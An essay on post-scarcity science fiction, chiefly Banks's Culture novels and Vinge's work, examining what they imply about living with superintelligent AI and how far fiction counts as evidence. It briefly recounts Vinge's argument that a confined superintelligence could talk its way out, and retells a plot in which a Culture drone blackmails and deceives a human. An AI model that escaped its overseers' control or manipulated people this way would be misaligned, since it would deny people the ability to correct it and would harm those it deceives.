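# Post-scarcity futures in science fiction and what they imply about living with superintelligent AI

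## Abundance, superintelligence and the novels that combine them

Post-scarcity fiction imagines societies in which machines make nearly everything people want at nearly no cost. It descends partly from technological utopias such as Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), in which economic equality was a central issue, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Economics* entry. Some later writers combined abundance with machines far more intelligent than people. The best-known examples are Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a galactic civilisation without money or laws, and Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In *Economics in science fiction*, Stoddard describes the usual method, which is to assume that scarcity is absent and ask what follows.

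### Cheap goods and clever machines

Post-scarcity is a condition in which the ordinary goods and services people want cost so little to produce that nobody goes without them. Despite the name, these goods can still be scarce in the economist's sense, which means that using them one way requires giving up some other use. A free good requires no such sacrifice from society. Bread that a shop gives away is not a free good, because making it took flour and a baker's time. Post-scarcity requires only that the bread be very cheap and that everyone get some.

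Many things remain scarce under that definition. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will make information, design and analysis very cheap while land, energy, physical resources and human time remain limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that as the cost of getting work done falls towards zero, things that depend on status, provenance or human contact become relatively more expensive. Handmade goods and live theatre keep their premium because nobody can mass-produce them. Even the most lavish of the fictional economies has some scarcity. Banks (1994) wrote in *A Few Notes on the Culture* that material scarcity is unknown there, yet its largest ships still need raw material, and a private starship is something of a status symbol for megalomaniacs.

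The second half of the definition, that nobody goes without, does not follow from the first. Goods can be cheap to make and still unaffordable for someone with no income. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) builds a formal model in which access depends on what people earn and on who owns the assets that remain scarce. The paper relied heavily on generative AI for its derivations and drafting, and its proofs had not yet had a final check, so it is more useful for stating the distinction than for supporting any particular result.

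Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in nearly those terms. He argued that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good and distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind that the definition covers. A "weakly" superhuman mind thinks as people do, only much faster. A "strongly" superhuman mind thinks in a qualitatively better way. Vinge illustrated the difference by suggesting that a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, might never add up to one human insight.

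Vinge gave the name Singularity to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* records that he first used the idea in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni*. John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in human history decades earlier, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the Singularity, and he thought that without them the world would get only "a glut of technical riches".

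So abundance and superintelligence can each exist without the other. In Frederik Pohl's story "The Midas Plague" (1954), machines produce so many goods, with no need of superintelligence, that every citizen must meet a burdensome quota of consumption. Vinge allowed that something similar could happen in reality if hardware stopped improving and nothing ever "woke up", and he thought people would probably look back on that future as a golden age. Conversely, the definition of superintelligence does not require the machine to share anything with anyone.

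Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity would want (the two may differ). Vinge's essay contains an early version of the problem. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines safe by confining them physically or by building rules into them. Vinge rejected both proposals, and argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the dangerous machines.

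### Two authors, four views

Iain Banks (1954–2013) was a Scottish novelist who added a middle initial for his science fiction. His Culture series consists of nine novels, a novella and two short stories, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). *The Player of Games* (1988) is the second novel. Some thirty trillion people live in the Culture, and superintelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and habitats. Banks explained his thinking behind the Culture in a 1994 essay, which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to the Usenet discussion network for him. He thought real artificial intelligence was "probably inevitable" if humanity survived, but only "quite possible" that such machines would agree to help their makers. He was still hopeful in a 2010 interview, which Kattullus quoted on the website MetaFilter in *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*. Banks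 said there that people might blunder into utopia, possibly with the help of AIs "smarter and more decent than we are".

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote fiction. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* was published in 1992 and shared the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, in 1993. It takes place in a galaxy divided into regions with different physics, the Zones of Thought, where location limits how intelligent anything can become. In the outermost region, human researchers wake a hostile superintelligence, the Blight, and the plot follows the attempt to stop it. Vinge presented his Singularity essay in March 1993, less than a year after the novel appeared, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He was therefore writing about the same prospect as a novelist and as a forecaster, which makes his work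 convenient for comparing fiction with forecasting.

This fiction and the arguments around it offer four views of life with such machines. In Banks's own view, benevolent superintelligent machines could produce so much that ownership and wages would lose their purpose. Nobody, human or machine, would have to work for anyone else, and people would spend very long lives more or less as they pleased.

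Critics see the citizens of the same society as pets. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, focuses on the Minds because they govern the worlds where Culture citizens live, and finds "dark places and puzzles" in this arrangement. On this view, people whose comfort depends on the goodwill of minds they could never overrule have lost something that the comfort does not replace.

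*A Fire Upon the Deep* suggests that ordinary people and superintelligences can coexist only where something limits machine intelligence. In the novel, the physics of the Zones sets that limit. Earth has no known Zones, so people here would have to impose a limit themselves and maintain it against everyone with a reason to break it.

On the remaining view, property and law matter more than the character of the machines. The same automated factories could supply everybody or enrich a few people, depending on who owns the factories and whatever stays scarce, and on what rules bind those owners. Economists make this argument more than novelists do, although some of the sharpest illustrations are stories.

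### What a novel can be evidence for

Readers who argue from these books tend to treat them as evidence of what would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, named this habit in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and criticized it at length in a 2007 post, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", his listener would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. People who ask this know the film is fiction, but they still treat it as a historical case, as though the war had happened on another planet much like Earth.

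Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that stories and forecasts have to meet different demands. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning may be far likelier than human heroes winning a war against robots, but would make a dull film. The needs of a story also shaped the Culture, which was good in the first place because the plot required it. Banks told Strange Horizons that the Culture began as the employer of a mercenary character, Zakalwe, and that to justify its dirty work, it had to be able to prove it was generally doing the right thing. Vinge needed human characters who could matter in a galaxy full of superintelligences, and the Zones give them places where they can.

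Even an author free of such pressures could not write a story that assigns probabilities to different versions of events. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero holds a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Characters may be uncertain, but the author must choose what happens, and each choice makes the story more vivid and less likely. Suppose that a future like the Culture needs five things: people build superintelligent machines, the machines want to look after them, they go on wanting to, no owner or government captures the proceeds, and people enjoy the result. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. A reader who finds each step plausible can easily conclude that the whole future is plausible too.

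Yudkowsky described the same loss in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the possibilities, and he estimated that the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which AIs keep people in capsules, needs roughly a hundred bits. Most of that evidence is needed just to justify considering the scenario among everything that might happen. Someone who opens the discussion with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" has skipped about 98 of the hundred bits.

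Authors choose their outcomes, which is clearest in stories that start from the same invention, a machine that copies any object. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups three of them. In George O. Smith's "Pandora's Millions" (1945), the duplicator brings down civilisation. In Ralph Williams's "Business as Usual, During Alterations" (1958), civilisation carries on. In Damon Knight's *A for Anything*, which grew out of a 1957 story, human labour is the only thing left worth having once every object is free, and the people with duplicators take slaves. Because each writer chose the outcome, these stories are not evidence of how likely collapse is.

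Knight's story does teach something, though, because fiction can expose an assumption in an argument. The claim that free goods must make people free assumes that goods are what the powerful want from other people, and Knight's story drops that assumption. Pohl's consumption quotas similarly challenge the idea that more is always better. A novel can also show that a set of conditions is consistent. In Banks's account, a society can live off intelligent machines without enslaving them, because machines well below the threshold of consciousness can do any factory job and conscious ones never have to. And when somebody calls an outcome inconceivable, a novel can supply a counterexample, and no estimate of probability is needed. The Minds show that superintelligent machines can be imagined without a war against humanity, and the Blight shows that great intelligence can be imagined without kindness.

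Even the claim that these conditions are compatible needs some care, because a novelist can leave out whatever would make them conflict. Banks conceded that the ring-shaped habitats where most of his citizens live might be physically impossible, since no arrangement of atoms may be strong enough to hold one together. Readers of the novels wouldn't notice, and they could just as easily miss an impossibility in the psychology of the Minds or in the economics.

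*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, a 2008 blog post, criticized "hard-core futurists", including Yudkowsky, for dismissing fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The best reply in defense of fiction is that forecasts and scenarios are invented too. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. Vinge reported Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for thirty years. Vinge also admitted that he could offer only analogies for the period after the Singularity, and he used a small piece of fiction to argue against confining a superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and to consider how many years they would need to talk their way out. If that counts as an argument,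 a longer and more careful story arguably should too.

The reply is right about scenarios. A narrative of the next ten years with no odds attached is no more testable than a novel, whoever wrote it and however many footnotes it has. The reply is less persuasive against actual forecasts. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and by 2031 we will know whether it came by 2030. No date can count against his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in this way. A forecaster can also hedge, as Vinge did in 2007 with a talk on what might happen if the Singularity did not come.

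Yudkowsky ultimately allowed fiction some value as evidence. He caught himself defending a claim about brain-computer interfaces by saying that Tunç Blumenthal, a character in another Vinge novel, had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that Blumenthal wasn't real. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include his best guess about the technology. An author's choice deserves about as much weight as the author's opinion would. That is a fair amount when Vinge writes about computing, but much less when anyone, including Banks, writes about the motives of a mind that nobody has yet met. Beyond that, a story's reasoning has to hold up without its characters.

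## How the Culture works

In his 1994 essay, Banks made the case for the Culture directly instead of through a story. He argued that life in space would weaken the power of states and companies, and that people who depend on each other for air would learn to share. He also argued that intelligent planning could outperform markets, and that machines too simple to be conscious could do the work. He opened by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist, but he presented the economic argument as his own belief about the real world, and admitted that it was profoundly unfashionable.

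### Why life in space would change politics

Banks thought that states and companies draw their power from territory. On a planet, a superior force can surround a rebellious town and wait. A ship or space habitat has to produce nearly everything it needs, so a government that besieges it has little to withhold. Anything that keeps people alive in a vacuum is fragile, so the government could still destroy the habitat, but it would then lose whatever the habitat produced. Banks also had a rule of thumb that a power that rounds up and kills a hundred rebels will face two or three hundred by the end of the day.

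In the fictional history, ships and habitats from seven or eight humanoid species broke away from their nation-states and commercial owners. They formed a loose federation about nine thousand years ago because they needed each other's support to stay independent. Banks conceded that the breakaway was the point where events could most easily have gone differently. He assumed that earlier rebels had lost, but argued that rebels need to win only once, while repression has to work every time.

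If revolts keep coming and the odds stay the same, one will probably succeed eventually. For illustration, if each revolt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But a government that learns from each revolt, or uses better computers to watch everybody, could push the next revolt's chance of success towards zero, and then the rebels might never win. Banks's argument also requires their victory to last. Presumably he thought it would because ships scattered across a galaxy are hard to round up again.

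Banks expected people inside each habitat to become more cooperative, because they would always know that they relied on one another and on the machinery around them. Over generations, this knowledge would change their ideas about property. Relations between habitats would stay casual, because none could easily compel another. He summed this up as "socialism within, anarchy without", and thought it would come about in the long run whatever kind of society the settlers started from.

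A shared air supply is weak support for Banks's prediction. Depending on the same air gives people a reason to cooperate, but it also gives great power to whoever controls it. Submarine crews depend on each other at least as much, and they live under strict command. The prediction holds only if everyone controls the life-support systems together, or if whoever controls them, usually a Mind in the Culture, can be trusted.

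Banks never told the story of the break. He wrote only that it was less easy and more troubled than the Culture's later manner would suggest. In his doctoral thesis, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman finds hints of a workers' revolution in the essay, although he grants that we will probably never know. He argues that the gap does little harm, because a utopia is valuable for making a radical break with the present thinkable. This is a fair defence of the novels, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know how a real society might make such a break.

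### Planning, money and work

Banks compared the market to evolution, because both try everything and keep what works. He could accept it as a way of managing resources as long as it never treated a conscious being as one of them. He objected that a market cannot distinguish idle matter from suffering people. An unemployed steelworker and an unused heap of steel both count as spare capacity, even though the steelworker has to eat. He also thought that markets cannot plan ahead, whereas intelligence can choose a distant goal and work towards it. He compared the market to an ordinary light and planning to a laser, which concentrates the same energy.

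By 1994, most governments that had tried planned economies had given them up. Banks thought these economies had all lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in setting the goals and in designing and carrying out the plans. Economists usually argue instead that planners lacked the information about costs and wants that prices carry. Banks did not address that objection, but his Minds may answer it, since a planner able to talk to everybody at once could ask them what they want. The political scientist Ivana Damnjanović notes in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (2023) that some writers now expect real AI to make planning efficient. But this would solve the planners' problem by handing the planning to machines, whereas Banks wanted citizens to take a larger part in it.

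In Banks's account, the Culture has moved beyond planning to an economy so much a part of social life that it hardly needs a separate name. Norman quotes Banks's remark that a chequebook is really a ration book. The Culture can do without money because it has enough for everybody and so has nothing to ration. Ownership loses its appeal for much the same reason. Damnjanović gives an example from the novella *The State of the Art*, in which a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977 and a crew member called Li becomes so taken with local customs that he insists on being paid. The ship makes him a flawless diamond the size of his fist, but he soon loses interest and has the ship put it in orbit around Neptune.

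Such a life would be much less attractive if it depended on slaves, including artificial ones, so it matters that Banks's factory machines are unconscious. The Culture's AIs would regard a factory's computer as a glorified calculator, and Banks thought it no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. In an interview with Roberts (2014), he contrasted the Culture with comfortable English novels set on university campuses, whose characters are free from toil only within an economic system that exploits other people. He said nobody could search the Culture, find a person it oppresses, grab them by the collar and shout "Here's your downtrodden masses!"

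The argument works only if machines can have the skill for every unpleasant job without being conscious, and if the people building them can tell which ones are conscious. Banks asserted the first condition without arguing for it. For the second, he allowed a margin of error by asking for machines "well below" the level of potential consciousness, but that margin helps only if the builders know roughly where that level is.

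Some factories would still need an intelligent supervisor. Banks thought the work would be light and interesting enough for a human or a conscious machine to enjoy, and that the Culture could adjust the amount of supervision to match how much people wanted to do. This follows from his view that people hate feeling useless as well as feeling exploited. Damnjanović cites a man in the novel *Use of Weapons* who studies which directions alien temples and graves face. His research is never finished because new examples keep turning up, so he also cleans tables, which is a job he can finish.

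### Room for thirty trillion people

Banks gives his most detailed figures for the Culture's living space. Its ring-shaped habitats, called Orbitals, are about three million kilometres across, and people live on the inner surface. Banks cheerfully admitted stealing the idea from the Ringworld, a much larger ring in Larry Niven's fiction. An Orbital orbits a star at a slight tilt and spins about once a day. The spin presses people against the surface as gravity would and creates day and night. Builders usually begin with a pair of slabs called Plates, each at least a thousand kilometres to a side, and add more pairs as the population grows until the ring closes.

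A finished ring is about ten million kilometres round and usually at least a thousand kilometres wide. That makes some ten billion square kilometres, or about twenty times the surface of the Earth. Banks calculated that the matter in one Earth, about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, would be enough for 1,500 Orbitals, and that each could eventually hold perhaps fifty billion people. The requirements for the whole population follow from that:

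30 trillion people ÷ 50 billion per Orbital = 600 Orbitals

600 Orbitals ÷ 1,500 per Earth mass = 0.4 of an Earth mass

Six hundred Orbitals is a minimum, since it assumes every one is full. Even ten times as many would use only four Earths' worth of matter, spread over a galaxy.

The inhabitants would not be crowded either. About a quarter of an Orbital's surface is land, so a full Orbital has about twenty people per square kilometre of land. Earth had about forty, using Banks's figure of six billion people. This agrees with his remark that the Culture would consider Earth overcrowded by a factor of about two.

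On Banks's figures, an Orbital needs about 400 tonnes of matter for each square metre of surface, while the Earth uses about 12 million tonnes, or thirty thousand times as much. Nearly all of a planet's matter is deep underground, where nobody lives, and mostly serves to hold people on the surface. An Orbital needs far less because it gets the same effect by spinning. The Culture would think it delinquent to take a planet apart for material. According to Banks, the comets and asteroids of an average solar system would nearly always provide enough for at least one full Orbital, and clearing them away also removes the objects most likely to hit it.

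Norman instead attributes the abundance to the Energy Grid, a limitless source of energy between universes in Banks's invented cosmology. He writes that the Culture turns this energy into matter and builds its habitats from the Grid alone. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, where Banks wrote that the Culture prefers scooping up matter to creating it from nothing, and that he had no idea what the Grid was, except that starships run on it. The disagreement affects what we can learn from the Culture, because using matter thirty thousand times more efficiently is an engineering proposal we can check, while a society with infinite energy from between universes would teach us nothing about one without it.

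A full-sized Orbital built from any known material would break, as Banks suspected it might. A ring that spins fast enough to imitate Earth's gravity needs a material so strong that a cable of it as long as the ring's radius could hang in Earth's gravity without snapping under its own weight. For an Orbital, that cable would be about 1.5 million kilometres long, but even the best steel wire would break at a few tens of kilometres. The ring would also have to support soil, seas and fifty billion people.

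Much of Banks's argument would hold even without Orbitals, though. The material strength a spinning habitat needs is proportional to its radius, so much smaller habitats could be built from ordinary materials and still avoid wasting matter as planets do. In the Culture, more people live in hollowed-out asteroids than on planets. The larger limitation is that these figures cover only living space, and Banks offered none for energy or manufacturing.

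### Votes, manners and ways out

Almost every Orbital has a Hub floating at its centre, which houses the AI in charge, often a Mind. There is no government above this AI. It runs or helps to run the transport, factories and maintenance, and also serves as telephone exchange and library.

According to Banks, anyone may generally call a referendum on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. When the issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim that the result would affect them may vote, including machines. People debate the issue beforehand on a free information network, where an individual can have the most influence. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the results. Humans help mainly as liaison officers, usually on a rota. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more someone wants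 power, the less of it they should get.

Ships are less democratic because a starship is effectively its Mind's body, which limits what passengers can sensibly vote on. But even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" if their guests suggest more parkland on board or a detour to watch a supernova.

Banks also described checks that work without a vote. Citizens can change sex over about a year, so if the Culture treated one sex better, more people would switch to it and everyone could see the imbalance. Most citizens also have glands that release drugs on command. If the majority chose to spend most of their time drugged, the others would know something was wrong with ordinary life, and Banks hoped they would try to improve it. Both checks depend on people being free to act on their preferences and on somebody caring about the result.

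The Culture has manners instead of laws. If someone behaves badly, people may stop speaking to them or inviting them to parties, and sarcastic anonymous articles about them may appear on the network. Even the limits on air travel over a particular Plate are a matter of manners. Theft makes little sense where nothing material is scarce. People who dream of ruling others mostly settle for elaborate games, many of them in virtual reality.

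The Culture responds to murder with more than bad publicity. It offers the murderer treatment and assigns a slap-drone, a robot that follows the person for life to make sure they never kill again. Causing the total loss of an AI's personality also counts as murder. The philosopher Joseph Heath considers slap-drones an entirely plausible extension of today's ankle monitors. In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), he argues that they would reduce reoffending to zero and deter other people, and that a society with them would not need a criminal justice system, one of the central functions of a state.

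The last claim goes too far. A slap-drone can prevent a second killing, but someone still has to establish who committed the first and whether it was an accident or self-defence. Banks described no trial. He also wrote that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, which can hardly be true of a slap-drone. The Culture does coerce people, though rarely and gently. When parents mistreat a child, people close to the child may supervise its upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small vote. The few AIs that turn out badly may choose cooperative redesign, a more limited role or a restricted exile.

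Anyone who dislikes all this can leave. Individuals who move to another civilisation lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact, the service that deals with other societies, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals. Contact can also interfere later, for example by following a would-be emperor who takes a private ship to some backward planet and doing whatever it thinks necessary to protect the people there.

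Whole habitats can leave the Culture more easily than individuals can. Just before the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, kept its technology, and became known as the Peace faction. Many of its members stayed out after the war because the majority would not renounce the future use of force. Banks wrote that the remaining fragments still included millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. His argument about space also applies to the Culture itself, because people who live on self-sufficient habitats can take their homes with them when they leave, though a dissenter can't do this if the neighbours and Hub want to stay.

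### Who makes the plan

Banks wanted citizens to choose the goals of a planned economy, help design the plans and help carry them out. In the Culture they can choose goals by referendum, but machines do most of the planning and the work. Banks told Roberts that Minds run "the really complicated stuff". Heath goes further, describing a "benevolent technocracy" in which AIs make all the important decisions. A post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money describes the Culture as the most anarchically free society imaginable, but one governed by Minds whose decisions are too fast and complex for any citizen to match.

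Banks might have replied that his demand for everyone to have a say applied to planned economies, which the Culture has outgrown. When people compete for steel and labour, the plan determines who gets them, so everyone needs a say in it. People in the Culture can have whatever they ask for, so most choices never need a collective decision, and the few that do, such as going to war, can be put to a vote.

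The reply is convincing enough for diamonds and dinners, but less so for decisions that a whole population has to share, such as whether to add another pair of Plates and what landscape to put on them. The Hub normally controls the construction. It also runs the library and the communications through which voters learn about their options, and it will probably carry out whatever they decide. It has one vote, like everyone else, but far more influence than any other voter. Damnjanović notes that one of Banks's later novels, *Excession*, somewhat undermines the idea that everyone concerned makes the decisions. The charge that the citizens are pets depends largely on how much such votes can mean.

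The Culture's political system is hard to classify. Scholars have mostly called it either a utopia or an empire, depending on whether they looked at life inside it or at Contact's interference in other societies. Damnjanović argues that it is both, and that neither word is sufficient. She prefers the label "Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism", a phrase that left-wing internet users coined around 2015. It builds on Aaron Bastani's programme for using automation to replace scarcity and work with abundance. "Gay" refers to a society in which gender norms have disappeared.

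Damnjanović tests the label against six features of full communism that Bertell Ollman compiled in 1977 from scattered remarks by Marx and Engels. She finds five of them in the Culture. People can move between kinds of work as they like, private property is gone, and technology gives them mastery over nature. No state coerces them, and divisions such as race, class and where people live have lost their meaning. She judges the Culture far too individualistic to have the sixth feature, which is that people's main motive is activity with and for others.

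The exception matters more than a score of five out of six suggests. Banks derived his "socialism within" from people's dependence on one another in a hostile environment. Once Minds keep everyone alive with little effort, citizens depend much less on one another and much more on the Minds. The Culture has kept common ownership but lost the reason Banks gave for it. Damnjanović's finding that the Culture has no apparatus of coercion is also generous, given the slap-drones. She does accept that the Culture retains one state function, coordination, and that AIs perform it.

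Other readers place the Culture in other political traditions. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, treats it as a civilisation built on anarchist principles, but argues that the role of its machines raises challenges beyond existing anarchist thought. The critic in The New Atlantis sees it as liberalism on the largest possible scale. Banks called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Each label partly fits, since the Culture's property arrangements are communist, its lack of laws is anarchist, and its respect for individual choice is liberal. But none of these traditions had to plan for administrators far more intelligent than everyone else, so the labels don't settle whether the citizens govern.

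Banks did not think abundance alone would produce good politics. He told Roberts that an "idealistic" utopia has escaped scarcity and can do more or less as it pleases, while a "practical" one is any society run for the general benefit with whatever it has. Hunter-gatherers could manage the practical kind, but he thought people almost never seriously tried, and would probably need to change their own genes to have any chance of succeeding. This is much gloomier than his 1994 claim that life in space would lead to socialism whatever society the settlers came from. If his later view was right, a selfish society that moved into space would probably remain selfish.

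## The Player of Games and the claim that generous societies win

Banks came to doubt that people would seriously try to build a fair society, but in *The Player of Games* he had one, the Culture, defeat a cruel empire at the empire's own game. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took the victory as a sign that the Culture's values tend to win. Heath thinks the Culture wins because its way of life spreads well, which doesn't make it morally good. The plot better fits a third explanation, that the Culture was far stronger than its opponent.

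### A game that decides who rules

Jernau Gurgeh is the Culture's most celebrated player of board games and similar contests, and he is bored. He wants to play for stakes, which are hard to find in a society without money. During a match against a talented young player, a drone (a conscious robot) called Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him cheat to achieve a perfect win that nobody in the Culture has managed before. Gurgeh accepts, misses the perfect win anyway, and learns that the drone has recorded his cheating. Special Circumstances, the covert branch of Contact, had expelled Mawhrin-Skel for its unstable personality and now wants to send Gurgeh on a long journey. The drone threatens to expose him unless he agrees to go and demands, as a condition, that Special Circumstances take it back.

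Gurgeh travels to the Empire of Azad, which shares its name with the game that holds it together. About every six years, some twelve thousand players enter the main tournament. The results decide their careers, and the winner becomes emperor. They play with cards and living, genetically engineered pieces, on boards large enough to walk around in. A ship's Mind tells Gurgeh that the game is as precise a model of life as anyone could construct, so the same qualities bring success in both. The game is also complex enough that players' tactics tend to reflect their politics.

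The tournament is less fair than the Azadians believe. Horová (2022) points out in *The State at Play* that only privileged players get the education and training they need for the higher rounds. According to the Wrong Questions blog post *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks* (2010), the ten-player groups of the first round never include more than one woman, so the others can gang up on her.

Gurgeh studies the game for two years on the way and then wins round after round. His opponents collude, officials try bribes and blackmail, and there are attempts on his life. In one match the loser faces castration. Gurgeh is close to defeat when he sees the slums of the capital, and the drone travelling with him, Flere-Imsaho, shows him broadcasts of torture and murder that only the elite may watch. He goes back and wins. By then the game has changed him too, and the drone notices a new callousness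 in his play, which it attributes partly to his thinking in the Azadian language.

Gurgeh plays the final against the emperor, Nicosar, on a planet where a wall of fire regularly sweeps round the only continent. The public doesn't know he is still playing, because the government has broadcast fake games in which he loses. During the match, Gurgeh realises that he has always arranged his pieces like the Culture, as a net of relationships "without any obvious hierarchy or entrenched leadership". Nicosar, who plays as the empire, has noticed the difference too, and tells Gurgeh in disgust that he treats a battle game "like some filthy dance". Facing defeat, Nicosar sets the board on fire, orders his guards to kill everyone present and attacks Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho deflects a shot from the emperor's weapon, and the shot kills Nicosar.

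The drone then explains why Contact involved Gurgeh. According to EBSCO's *The Culture Series by Iain Banks*, Contact designed his participation to discredit the game and, through it, Azadian society. The night before the final, the drone had told Nicosar that the Culture would take over his empire by force if he lost. Horová interprets the threat as a way of making the emperor abandon the rules, so that the empire would destroy itself. A ship later tells Gurgeh that the empire fell apart without the Culture having to step in. He never learns that Flere-Imsaho was Mawhrin-Skel in disguise, or that the same agent had blackmailed him, guided him and saved his life.

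This drone also turns out to be the narrator, and it admits making up what it could not know, such as Gurgeh's thoughts. His realisation that he has been playing as the Culture is one of those thoughts, so the reader learns the moral of the match from an agent of the winning side who may have invented it. Nicosar's outburst is somewhat better evidence, since he said it aloud, but we have only the drone's word for that too.

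### Amodei's winning strategy

Amodei mentioned the novel at the end of an essay about what could go right with AI. He had described a world in which AI helps defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and strengthen democracy over five to ten years. This world seemed to him both radical and oddly obvious, as if many different attempts to imagine a good world would end up in roughly the same place. He thought Gurgeh's victory illustrated a similar idea, because the Culture's values had proved "a winning strategy" even in a game that a ruthless society had designed for itself.

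Amodei explained the success of the Culture's values by calling them "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". It is easy to argue that children shouldn't die of a preventable disease, and from there that everyone's children have the same right and that we should all work together to protect them. Similarly, most people agree that someone who hurts others without need should be punished, and from there it is easy to want punishments to be consistent. Amodei thought that intuitions like these add up in a way that destructive impulses often don't, and eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy. He called this a "statistical tendency", though not an inevitable one, and thought AI could help people get there sooner.

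Amodei warns in the same essay that the good outcomes it describes will take a huge amount of effort and struggle, and that victory over authoritarian governments is not assured, so he did not mean that decency wins automatically. In January 2026 he published a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he wrote to jar people and detail the risks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He used the novel to write about human values, with AI as a faster way to realise them, and did not use it to argue that AI would treat people well because kindness pays.

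Amodei's argument is about how people come to agree, but Gurgeh beats Nicosar without persuading him. Nicosar finds the Culture's way of playing repulsive and would rather burn everything than accept the result, so the match is a poor illustration of values that "pull everyone together onto the same side". The rest of the empire isn't persuaded either. Amodei expects free information to weaken dictatorships as long as the dictators can't censor it, but Azad's rulers can, and the regime falls while most of its subjects still believe that Gurgeh lost.

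A narrower claim is that the Culture's values make for better play. Readers can't check this, because Banks never gives the rules of Azad. Gurgeh also had other advantages. He was the most accomplished player among the Culture's trillions of people, he had mastered games from dozens of civilisations, a ship's Mind had coached him, and he could use his drug glands to improve his game. A player with these advantages and the emperor's politics might also have won. The Wrong Questions review argues that to win at Azad, one has to think like an Azadian and value conquest over cooperation. If so, Gurgeh reached the final partly by becoming more like his opponents.

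Gurgeh himself defends the Culture on different grounds. When Nicosar tells him that life is not fair, he replies that people can aim for fairness: "You can choose to do so, or not. We have." This defence rests on choice, so it would be just as good if he were losing.

### Heath's contagious culture

Heath explains the Culture's success without assuming that its values are right. He begins with how a culture meets a society's practical needs. A society under constant military threat celebrates martial virtues, and one with strict working hours prizes punctuality. In the past, a culture usually spread because it supported institutions that made its society rich or powerful, as Rome's did. Today nearly every country accepts the need for a market economy and a bureaucratic state, which solve many of the old problems almost mechanically, whatever the local culture. Heath infers that cultures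 now compete more on how readily people adopt them and pass them on.

Heath borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of a meme, a piece of culture that people copy from one another. A meme such as a chain letter can spread without doing anyone any good, as long as it persuades enough readers to send it on. Heath's historical example is missionary religion. Chinese fleets visited Africa in the fifteenth century, found nothing they wanted and went home, whereas European ships carried priests, who stayed because they saw millions of people whose souls they believed needed saving.

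Because machines run the Culture, its way of life no longer has to help anyone grow food or keep order. Heath thinks the culture that prevails in such conditions will be the most contagious one. Long lives, drugs, sex and freedom from work make the Culture attractive, and Contact spreads it by finding less advanced societies and helping whichever side shares its values. Contact never runs out of willing supporters, because these good works, which Banks called "secular evangelism" in *Consider Phlebas*, give comfortable people a sense of purpose. The Culture tries harder to spread as it comes to rely more on this work for meaning.

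Heath thinks the same need for meaning explains why the Culture fought the Idirans to the end. The Idirans expected the soft, pleasure-loving Culture to give up quickly, but it kept fighting through 851.4 billion casualties because defeat would have undermined its belief in its own good works. Heath compares the Culture with the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet. He thinks Banks tricks readers into sympathising with a society like the Borg, most obviously in *The Player of Games*.

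Heath and Amodei both believe that people find the Culture's values hard to resist. Amodei takes this as a sign that the values are sound. If Heath is right, their appeal doesn't show that, because an idea can spread widely without being sound, as chain letters do.

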